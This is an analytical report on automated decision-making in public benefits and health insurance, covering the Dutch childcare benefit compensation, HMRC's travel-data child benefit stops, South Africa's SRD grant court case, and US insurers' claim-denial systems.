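About 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee early in 2026. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, a statement on the Dutch government's website, estimated that helping them all would take another 15 years. That implies 600 parents a year, close to the roughly 550 opinions the committee issued in 2025.

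The committee had already sped up, from 172 opinions in 2023 to 405 in 2024. It might have passed 900 in 2025 if some parents had not switched to another route and the rules for calculating damage had not changed. Even at 900 a year, clearing the queue would have taken ten years. To clear it in two, the committee would have needed to decide 4,500 cases a year, about eight times as many as it managed, and UHT was struggling to recruit experienced lawyers.

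### The move to fixed amounts

In January 2025 a committee under Van Dam advised the government to replace this system. To pay parents faster, it proposed two routes for additional damage that both use the same generous scale of fixed amounts, according to a government letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The government accepted the advice and asked the parents in the committee's queue to choose a route.

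A foundation, SGH, runs one route, in which staff help parents record their story and analysts then apply the scale. The other, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), opened on 2 December 2025. Parents complete it mainly online, preferably with a lawyer or someone they trust. Both routes end in a settlement offer that the parent can accept or refuse.

Under the scale, officials establish that Nadia lost her job because of the debt, then look up the amount of compensation. They do not have to reconstruct the career she would have had, but someone still has to read her account, so the scale lies somewhere between bulk correction and individual assessment.

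SGH reached about 1,300 settlements in 2025, more than twice the number of opinions from the Committee for Actual Damage. For 2026 it planned to handle 100 parents a week with about 120 analysts, for a total of 4,620. That would be a large increase, but far below the 14,000 a year that the government first expected and later abandoned as unrealistic. By March 2026, more than a thousand parents had chosen MijnHerstel, but only about 50 had finished.

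By 10 March, the old committee's queue had fallen to around 7,000. Most of the parents who left it had moved to another queue and had not yet received any money.

### Whether fixed amounts fit real losses

Under a compensation scale, people with different losses can receive the same payment. If Nadia's income fell by €5,000 for one year and her neighbour closed a business that would have supported her until retirement, a payment that is generous to Nadia may cover little of her neighbour's loss.

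Rijksoverheid acknowledges that the fixed amounts may not suit a limited number of parents, such as those with high medical costs or a lasting loss of income through illness or the closure of a business. These parents can ask for an individual calculation after completing one of the two routes. But officials then look more closely at the size of the loss and whether the debt caused it, so the result may be lower than the fixed amount. This suggests that the scale, which was designed to be generous, overpays some people.

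Through a smaller route, UHT negotiated individual settlements with parents and their lawyers. It had reached 182 agreements by the end of 2025, with an average of €100,070 and a median of €74,480. These amounts show how much losses can vary. The average is so far above the median because a few parents had very large losses, and a fixed scale serves those parents worst. Parents who took this route may not be typical, however.

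Nobody seems to know how far the payments already made differ from actual losses. When members of parliament asked in how many cases compensation had exceeded the damage, the government could give only the distribution of awards in its March answers. About 60 percent of recognised parents had received the €30,000 minimum and 40 percent had received more. Finding out would require investigating each parent's losses, which the scale is meant to avoid.

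The case for paying most parents fixed amounts seems strong. An exact award in 2041 is worth little to someone who needs to pay rent now, and parents with unusual losses can still ask for an individual calculation. That option is useful only if few people choose it, because thousands of requests would create another queue.

### Courts and the target of 2027

The government aims to finish all financial compensation by the end of 2027. In March 2026 it called this achievable but identified slow handling of objections and more requests for individual calculations than it had planned for as risks.

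Almost 20,000 parents had applied for additional damage by then, and about 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. The routes together would have to complete roughly 180 cases a week to deal with the other 16,700 or so by the end of 2027. SGH planned for 100 a week, so MijnHerstel would need to complete about 80, more than it had completed in all of its first three months.

On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, found that decisions on actual damage had stopped completely. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the court saw no sign that high penalties sped up the government's decisions. The court couldn't identify a realistic deadline, so it returned to the standard two weeks and stopped attaching penalties. According to Joop's opinion piece *De Raad van State beschermde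 de overheid. De rechtbank trekt een grens* (2026), penalties are suspended until 3 June 2027, and the court expected the open claims to take about 18 years without intervention.

A lower court, the District Court of Midden-Nederland, refused to follow this in three cases. It said the law doesn't allow a judge to leave out the penalty, and without one a parent has no way to enforce a ruling. It gave the government 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52, with a penalty of €50 a day after that, up to €15,000. Joop agrees with the lower court and argues that the Council of State used the government's own failure as a reason to weaken parents' rights.

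The Council of State's doubts about penalties are plausible, given that UHT missed 79 percent of its court deadlines despite the penalties. A court deadline can move one parent's file to the front of the queue, but it doesn't add staff, so parents without a court order may wait longer. The lower court is more convincing on the two-week limit. Everyone knew the government would miss it, so parents couldn't use it to predict when a decision would come.

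In September the government sent parliament its next progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). In the covering letter, the government was more optimistic than the Council of State and said that MijnHerstel had picked up speed since the winter.

### What the State owes the children

The repair operation also pays fixed amounts to children. The amount depends only on the child's age on 1 July 2023, not on what the child lost, and ranges from €2,000 for those under six to €10,000 for those who were already adults. The government describes the money as a helping hand, and by the end of 2025 it had recognised 122,715 children.

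On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague held the State liable for the harm to three children of one recognised mother. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, in De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports that over eight benefit years the tax administration reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her, some of it rightly. From 2017 it took part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her home twice, which the State did not dispute. She eventually received €197,092, all of which she said went on debts, and the children received €8,000, €6,000 and €8,000.

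The State argued that these payments were enough and that its liability to the mother did not extend to her children. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court partly agreed. The rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who applies for it, so breaking them does not in itself wrong the child. But the government also has a general duty of care, and the UN children's rights convention requires it to consider the interests of any child its decisions affect. The State could have foreseen the consequences of deducting one debt after another from the family's other benefits, and it had given too little thought to the children who depended on that income.

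The ruling covers only this family. The court called the case exceptional because of the sums and the number of years involved, and stressed that the State is not liable to every child in the scandal. It did not set an amount of compensation because it had too little information to say what harm the children had suffered, and the file suggested that other events in the family had also affected them. The court planned a hearing on the next steps and strongly advised both sides to settle.

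Other children now have an argument to try, but each would have to show that the State had been careless towards them in particular and which of their losses came from the debts. If even a small share of the 122,715 did so, the courts would have to carry out the kind of case-by-case inquiry that the government abandoned for the parents' claims. On 3 December Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the state secretary about the ruling on behalf of three parties in parliament.

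## British child benefit: payments stopped on travel data and then restored

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. By mid-November HMRC had settled roughly three-quarters of these families' cases, while thousands of Dutch parents were still waiting after five years.

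### A flight out and no flight back

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and the parent who claims it generally has to live in the UK. After the first claim, HMRC may not contact the parent again until the child turns 16. It therefore relies on parents to report that they have emigrated, and some don't.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, explains how HMRC tried to find them. HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and national insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared these with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. This was a database match with a fixed threshold, much like the one that stopped Ruth's rent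 money.

Orla, a hypothetical mother in Belfast, flies to Spain for a week in July. She comes home through Dublin airport and takes a bus across the land border. The Home Office has a record of her outward flight but not of her return, so she still appears to be abroad, and after 12 weeks she appears to have emigrated.

The same could happen to a family that flew to France and came back by ferry, because the match used only flight data. Some families had never left. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the data includes people who cancel or miss the plane. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

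The period the match covered also grew from 12 months in a pilot to five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only afterwards. The longer period made the match more likely to flag parents for an absence before their child was born.

### The check that HMRC left out

HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff checked the people the Home Office had matched to travel data against records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. A claimant whose UK employer was still paying them every month had probably not moved abroad. Staff removed 527 people this way before HMRC contacted them.

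HMRC then stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for evidence. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, which it considered a good result. But even with the PAYE check in place, HMRC had stopped payments to 1,411 people in the pilot who were entitled to them.

For the full campaign, HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of similar work on tax credits. They weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff, decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Staff made the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister's written answer to parliament, says HMRC removed the check to streamline the process. The National Audit Office's account is more informative, because it shows that HMRC dropped the step that most needed human judgment when it was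 short of experienced staff.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making and that staff suspended the payments themselves. This matters legally because British law attaches extra safeguards to decisions that software makes alone. Staff involvement still gave Orla little protection. Staff had guidance and could allow for circumstances such as a request for more time, but without the PAYE record they had little that could contradict the travel data. They lacked the information needed for meaningful human review and, in HMRC's own judgment, the experience to use it.

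### Who noticed

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and several thousand a week by October. Families in Northern Ireland who had flown from Belfast and returned through Dublin found that their benefit had stopped. Reporters from The Detail and the Guardian then found cases across the UK (The Detail, *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*).

HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased and members of parliament raised cases, although its count of complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening them until the end of the month.

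The fault came to light in Northern Ireland, but most of the families affected lived elsewhere. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that HMRC had opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and found 744 of the families (90 percent) eligible. Those 744 make up about 5 percent of all the families whose payments HMRC stopped wrongly.

PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director, said the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the Dublin problem. This explanation is not very convincing. If 90 percent of those cases had also been false alarms, there would have been about 126, enough to notice if anyone had sorted the results by region. The PAYE check may have hidden some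 of the pattern by removing people in work before HMRC wrote to them.

### Why the payments came back quickly

At the end of October HMRC began running a simplified PAYE check on every open case. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments to people who were evidently still working in the UK. HMRC could make these corrections in bulk because it already held the evidence, which it had failed to look at. Other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC backdated the payments it restored.

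Like the Australian government, HMRC could work out from its own records what it owed each family. Its task was otherwise easier than in Australia or the Netherlands. It had suspended most of the payments rather than ended them, so it did not have to overturn a final decision or wait for a court. The mistake was also only a few weeks old when the press reported it. HMRC could fix it without giving up the campaign, whereas the Australian government would have had to admit that the whole method behind Robodebt was unlawful.

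HMRC was also willing to accept weaker evidence. The National Audit Office thinks telephone confirmation probably made it easier for people to show they were eligible, and HMRC says its simplified PAYE check favoured claimants. Some people who had moved abroad may therefore have kept their benefit.

### How many families were entitled to the money

HMRC has since found that the most widely reported figures, which it gave parliament in January 2026, were wrong. According to those figures, 17,048 of the 23,794 families were entitled to their benefit and 1,109 were not, which left 5,637 unresolved. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of another letter from Marks, explains that HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened.

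| Position | Eligible | Ineligible | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as reported in January | 17,048 (71.6%) | 1,109 (4.7%) | 5,637 (23.7%) |
| End of December 2025, as later corrected | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 (4%) | 10,000 (42%) |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 (39%) | 100 (less than 1%) |

The corrected figures are rounded. The National Audit Office's press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a much lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently because it leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the PAYE check. With them, the audit office's own count is 14,156.

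The number of ineligible families rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, largely because people who were entitled to the money tended to answer first. HMRC ended the benefit of those who did not respond. In January, according to PublicTechnology, it presumed that people who had ignored its letters and calls had left the country. This was reasonable, since an emigrant may never see a letter sent to an old address, but it will be wrong for some people who were ill, had moved within Britain or couldn't face the form. By July, successful requests for reconsideration had helped reduce the total to 9,300, and Marks thought it might fall a little further.

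Even so, HMRC used the travel data to find thousands of people who should not have been receiving child benefit. It estimates that the first campaign saved £60 million.

### What the families lost

At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week stop would hold back about £360. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. For trips to most European countries, HMRC also sent claimants an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. Claimants described having to produce medical records or large numbers of bank statements at short notice.

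HMRC corrected most of its errors quickly but did very little to repair the harm they caused. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. They made up roughly one in 280 of the families who were entitled to their benefit. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) records that people had to ask HMRC to review their losses, and that HMRC paid only those who could show financial loss or distress. HMRC presents the low total as a good sign, but a parent who borrowed money for six weeks and then got the benefit back may not have thought it worth applying.

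### What HMRC changed

HMRC restarted the campaign in March 2026, at first opening only 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the PAYE check to the start of the process, added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data match, and excluded claimants from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It also shortened the form. Families now have at least a month to reply before HMRC stops any payments.

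The month's notice is probably the most important change, because the match still picks out many people who have not emigrated. By late July HMRC had closed about 650 of some 4,100 new cases and found that slightly more than half of those families were entitled to their benefit. The ineligible share may rise, as it did in the first campaign. Entitled families who replied in time had to do some paperwork but lost no income. The PAYE check doesn't cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up the majority of cases, according to The Detail.

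The safeguards also reduce the campaign's savings, which HMRC now expects to be less than the £350 million over five years that it originally forecast. To limit the shortfall, Marks proposes searching a longer period for people who have left, with a check to exclude absences that came before the benefit award.

### A model that chooses whom to review

Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) examine existing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. These targeted case reviews began in 2022, and PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the government has extended them to 2031. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect them to reach millions of claimants. In 2026 the DWP began trialling a machine-learning model that selects claims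 for staff to review.

The DWP bases its case on savings and on having a person make the decision. It says staff reviewed over a million cases and stopped more than £1 billion in incorrect payments, and it expects the total to reach £13.6 billion by 2030. It also argues that finding an overpayment early keeps the claimant out of debt. This is a fair point, because a claimant who is overpaid for three years has much more to pay back. But the savings are for the whole review programme and do not show how much the model adds.

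Critics point out that only about 21 percent of reviews find an error. At that rate, a million reviews would include about 790,000 people whom the DWP had paid correctly. These people may still have to find documents and worry about losing their income. Critics can also point to an earlier machine-learning system, described in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that assesses requests for an advance on a first payment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who used that case to argue that departments should be open about such tools.

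The model could still be useful with a hit rate of 21 percent. If staff found errors in 10 percent of claims chosen at random, a model that raised the rate to 21 percent would spare many people a pointless review. The harm also depends on what happens during the review. HMRC's travel data had a higher hit rate, 39 percent, but HMRC stopped payments to everyone flagged before hearing from them.

Staff review can protect a Universal Credit claimant from losing money because of a high score alone, if the payment continues and the reviewer has evidence besides the score. But it does not protect anyone from being selected for review. If the model selects too many single mothers or recent immigrants, those groups will face more demands for documents and have more of their mistakes found than other people, even if caseworkers decide every file correctly. Caseworkers are unlikely to notice this because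 they see only the claims the model selects, which also means they cannot find errors in the rest.

The DWP could test for both problems by mixing randomly chosen claims into the model's selections, without telling staff which were which. The random claims would show how common errors are in each group of claimants, and whether the model picks some groups more often than their error rates justify.

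## South Africa's relief grant: a court rejects automated checks that serve millions

About eight million South Africans receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, a payment of R370 (about US$23) a month for adults with little or no income. Software checks government databases and bank accounts to decide who qualifies. In January 2025 a High Court judge ruled the checks unlawful. The government appealed and was still running them in late 2026, whereas Britain's tax authority changed its methods within months of its child benefit errors.

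### From application to refusal

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for unemployed people aged 18 to 59. According to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), people can apply only online. The form asks how they usually pay for necessities and how much money they received in the last month, including gifts.

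The South African Social Security Agency then looks for the person in other government databases, including those of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also asks the person's bank how much money came into the account that month. If the total is above R624, the system refuses the grant. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank check overrides the databases if they conflict. The bank check only compares a total with a fixed limit, although some commentary on the case refers to AI.

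Applicants who disagree with a decision have 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, but the regulations bar any evidence that was not in the original application, and the application form has no place to upload extra documents.

Two lawyers at the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, which represents an outside organisation that made arguments in the appeal, illustrate the problem with an example in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick. Suppose Lerato has no income. Her aunt dies, and eight relatives each send her R300 towards the burial. She pays the undertaker the whole R2,400 and applies for the grant. The bank reports deposits of R2,400, which is above the R624 limit, so the system refuses her the R370 grant. If she appeals the refusal, she can't submit the undertaker's invoice, and the bank's figure hasn't changed.

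The system goes wrong in Lerato's case because it treats every deposit as money to live on. Its data about her is accurate, unlike the wage data that cost Ruth her rent money, and it covers the right month, unlike Daniel's averaged income.

### How many people apply, and how many get the grant

The first three rows of the table come from Twala's judgment, and the last from figures given at the appeal hearing in August 2026.

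| Month | Applications | Approved or paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Over 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | Just over 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |
| August 2026 | About 15 million people on the system | About 8.5 million | 57% |

The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and he blames the updated digital application process. Both numbers are in the judgment, but they are not comparable. The 5.6 million is for a single month, while the 16 million may count everyone who received at least one payment, since Twala says only that more than 16 million people benefited "in the initial stages". Approvals fell by about half between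 March and April 2022, from 10.9 million to 5.6 million.

Applications also fell by about half, and the system approved the same share in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied. The new regulations closed every application route except the online one. They also cut the income limit to R350 from R595, which had applied only in appeals, and this may have discouraged people. Timing probably contributed too. The regulations came out on 22 April and, at least in their later form, covered only applications made since 1 April, so some people may not have reapplied yet.

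Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the lower limit in court, and the government agreed in a settlement to raise it to R624. By March 2023 applications were back to 14 million, even though people still had to apply online, so the online process can't explain all of the fall in April 2022. But the share of applications approved had dropped by ten percentage points, and the checks may be part of the reason.

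The budget fell from R44 billion to R36 billion in 2023/24, enough to pay R350 a month to about 8.6 million people instead of 10.5 million. Twala attributes the cut to the lower number of approvals. Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice, the think tank that brought the case, says in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the National Treasury fixed the budget first and officials then had to keep the number of recipients within it. The 2023 cut can't have caused the fall in approvals a year earlier, but the 2022 regulations already limited payments to the money available, so the budget may still have influenced the rules.

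### How many refusals are wrong

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit, which the judgment cites. The report suggested that the system falsely rejected 35 percent of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. A large error rate is plausible because the unemployment data was one to two years old and many people had since lost their jobs. But the researchers inferred the rate from the age of the data, and checking a random sample of refused applicants would give better evidence.

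Jason Brickhill is the lawyer for the institute and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group that joined it in bringing the case. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports his claims that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99 percent fail. He called this a "massive red flag". The failure rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because a tribunal would also reject most appeals if the first decisions were sound. It also isn't evidence that they were sound, because a tribunal that can't accept the undertaker's invoice will refuse Lerato whether or not the first decision was right.

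### Why the High Court rejected the checks

The government argued that the grant could have stricter procedures than other grants because it was temporary. Twala disagreed, noting that the grant now falls under the same law as the others, whose claimants can apply in person. Government lawyers had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone from a relative or their chief. Twala found it unreasonable to exclude people who had no phone or signal, or who did not know how to use the website.

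Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government wanted claimants to update their own entries. Twala called this "absurd" because the databases belong to the government. He also had sworn statements from refused claimants, which the government had not contradicted. The Institute for Economic Justice says 79 grant applicants gave statements supporting the case.

Twala defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as other regular money to which the person has a legal right. Under these definitions, Lerato's income and financial support are both zero. The bank check can't apply these definitions because it uses only the amount received, not the reason for it. The agency's own reports had described the check as a blunt instrument. Twala held that the fully automated check was unfair and violated the constitutional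 rights to equality and social assistance.

The judge also found that the government used the checks with the "ulterior purpose" of excluding eligible people to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify but budgeted for only 10.5 million. The finding about purpose is less secure than the rest of his reasoning. The government kept using databases it knew were wrong, which shows at least that it tolerated the exclusions. It is harder to show that it chose the checks in order to exclude eligible people, because a government worried about fraud might have chosen them too.

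However, Twala rejected the institute's challenge to the questions on the application form, including the one about gifts, because officials may ask about money that they must then disregard.

### What the court ordered

Twala declared several of the regulations invalid. He struck down both checks, the ban on new evidence in appeals, and the rule that payments depend on available funds. He also added words allowing people to apply at the agency's offices and wrote his definitions of income and financial support into the order. He found the R370 payment and the R624 limit too low, and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising them, instead of the two years or so it had asked for.

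A separate order concerned people whom the system had approved but the agency had not paid. Every month, 10 to 15 percent of successful claimants did not receive their payment. The government said some had not supplied correct bank details or phone numbers. Twala declared the failure to pay unlawful and ordered a plan to fix that too.

He replaced the online-only rule with a workable one but did not replace the two checks. On a strict reading, the agency could have verified poverty only through the claimant's own declaration and the questionnaire. The institute had proposed a narrower remedy, under which the agency would ignore the bank check until it fixed specified faults, such as counting transfers within a household twice. That remedy might have been easier to defend on appeal.

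### Cost, fraud and fifteen million files

The Treasury, which joined the case to oppose it, says the country can't afford the judgment. The Treasury put the cost at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the payment and the income limit rise, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The state already spends about R250 billion a year on social grants.

Most of that dispute is about how generous the grant should be, not the cost of reading bank accounts correctly. The government told the High Court that a narrower definition of income could add as much as R60 billion a year to the grant's cost. But paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people in the government's estimate would cost about R81 billion, or R48 billion more than the 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion. The R60 billion figure can be right only if the new definition would also admit millions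 of people outside that estimate.

Brickhill replied that his clients wanted gradual increases closer to inflation, like the R20 rise in 2024, which cost about R2 billion. He accepted that the government may limit the number of beneficiaries, but said it should do so openly by changing who qualifies.

The Treasury's argument about fraud is stronger. A bank record can reveal a monthly wage that an applicant who claims to have no income hasn't declared. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but he cited no estimate of how much fraud the checks prevent, so it is hard to say how many mistaken refusals they could justify.

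Herman van Eeden, the lawyer for the agency and the Department of Social Development, argued that the number of claimants makes automation unavoidable. He said staff could never do the online system's work for 15 million people a month, and that human processing would bring "administrative paralysis". At five minutes each, reviewing 15 million files for the R370 grant would take 1.25 million hours, or the full-time work of about 8,300 people at 150 hours a month.

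But the High Court had not ordered officials to examine every file. Brickhill said the order on applications only gave another option to the minority who can't apply online. Proper appeals would also need far fewer staff. At 15 minutes each, a million appeals a month would take 250,000 hours, or about 1,700 people. The agency could reduce the number of appeals by using software to ask applicants like Lerato about their deposits before refusing them. Van Eeden's warning is a stronger objection to the order striking down the checks, because the agency also uses them every month on existing beneficiaries. He said payments would stop while the agency redesigned the programme.

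### The appeal hearing

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Its judges repeatedly questioned whether the system was fair to vulnerable claimants. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people too poor to buy a cellphone could not get help at the agency's offices. The government's lawyers pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill answered that the kiosks were a pilot at some offices, and that people could not expect help at every office.

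Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could correct their details and appeal. The government had already conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow because it barred new evidence, and said it would not oppose a wider one. A wider appeal would let Lerato explain the R2,400, but she would have to go without the grant while she waited.

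The Global Center on AI Governance took part as a friend of the court, which let it offer arguments without being a party to the case. Its lawyer argued that when an automated system refuses someone the support they need to survive, that person is owed individual reasons they can understand. The centre also relied on section 71 of South Africa's data protection law, which limits purely automated decisions and gives people a right to human intervention. It did not ask the court to ban automation.

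The judges reserved judgment. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported on 25 November that the ruling was still pending. The government has a policy ready to replace the grant, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the court. The government has decided to extend the grant to March 2028.

### What the appeal did to the orders

In March 2025 Twala gave the government permission to appeal against his whole judgment. The institute wanted him to limit the appeal to certain orders, but he thought that would delay a final decision. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order it challenges, so the government did not have to open its offices to applicants, stop the checks or produce the plans while the appeal was pending.

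GroundUp reported in August 2026 that the agency still checked bank accounts every month. Van Eeden's defence of the database checks shows that they were still running too. The payment was still R370 and the income limit R624. Briefly News' *SASSA confirms two November SRD payment dates and a possible extension date* (2026) says the existing rules will remain until the minister publishes new regulations. Lerato would therefore get the same refusal nearly two years after the court declared the checks unlawful.

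### Whether earlier refusals could be found and paid

None of Twala's orders requires back pay for people the system refused in earlier years. Even if the government loses the appeal, those people would need a further order or a government decision to pay them.

People who were approved but not paid should be the easiest to compensate. The agency has already accepted their claims, so it mainly needs a working way to send the money.

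Refused claimants are a harder case. They applied online, and the agency says it tells them the reason for refusal, so it should be able to list those who failed the bank check if it kept the records. But the list would include both Lerato and people who were earning a wage. The agency could ask each of them to explain deposits from years ago, or it could use a rule, such as paying everyone whose deposits went above the limit only once or twice in a year, since Twala's definition of income requires regular payments. That rule would wrongly include some casual workers and miss people who often hold money for relatives.

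If the 2021 estimate of 4.5 million wrongful rejections were right, paying those people R350 a month for one year would cost about R19 billion, more than half the grant's budget for 2024/25. South Africa would have to find money it had never paid out, unlike the Australian government, which could refund Robodebt victims with money it had taken from them.

The agency has no record of some of the people it excluded. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the campaigners' estimate that the online-only system shuts out about 14 percent of eligible people because they lack internet access. That would be roughly 2.6 million of the 18.3 million who are eligible. Many of them may never have applied, so the agency would have no refusal to correct and no proof of their income at the time.

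## Health insurance in the United States: doctors who sign and patients who rarely appeal

South Africa's software refuses grant applicants without anyone opening their files. In the United States, by contrast, many states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At one large insurer, doctors met this requirement by signing refusals in batches. Most patients never appeal, although in some programmes those who do usually win.

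### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the insurer Cigna used for low-cost claims. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it would pay for each one. The system used a fixed rule, with no machine learning, to turn down claims if the procedure and diagnosis did not match on the list.

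The refusals then went to Cigna's medical directors, doctors employed to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals electronically without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do fifty. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor signed 121,000 of the refusals.

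The same doctor signed a letter to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with bone pain. Cigna would not pay for his $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

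Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the system does not deny anybody care, because the reviews happen after treatment. That last point is fair for care already given, but a patient who has had to pay for one test may skip the next.

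The claim about speeding up payment is harder to reconcile with Cigna's own documents. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, at a time when it paid for every such test without looking at the file. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and it added the test. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Even at $200 each, reviewing those claims this way would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings. If Cigna had had to read the files, it would probably have kept paying for the tests.

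Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would add administrative expense, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. How far that second claim holds depends on how many of the refused tests were unnecessary, and a doctor can't judge that without opening the file.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". If a court or regulator ordered a remedy, bulk correction would be fairly easy. Cigna could search its records for each pair of codes and pay everyone it had refused, though it would have to accept paying for some tests that really were unnecessary.

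### A forecast of when the patient should go home

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Tens of millions of them have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. After a hospital stay, many need weeks of therapy in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it.

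naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used a trained model called nH Predict to estimate how long that care should last. The model compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of earlier patients, and returns an expected length of stay. It does not refuse anything itself, so the dispute is about what staff did with the forecast.

Helen, a hypothetical 82-year-old, breaks her hip. The model predicts 17 days in a nursing home because similar patients went home after about that long. In her second week she catches an infection and can't do her exercises. If the nursing home is using the forecast to plan her discharge, it can change the date, but if the insurer stops paying on day 17 because of the forecast, it is using the forecast to decide her coverage.

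In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model in place of doctors' judgment. They claim that more than 90 percent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and that the company kept using the model because it knew only about 0.2 percent of policyholders would appeal. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which the company says follow Medicare's coverage criteria.

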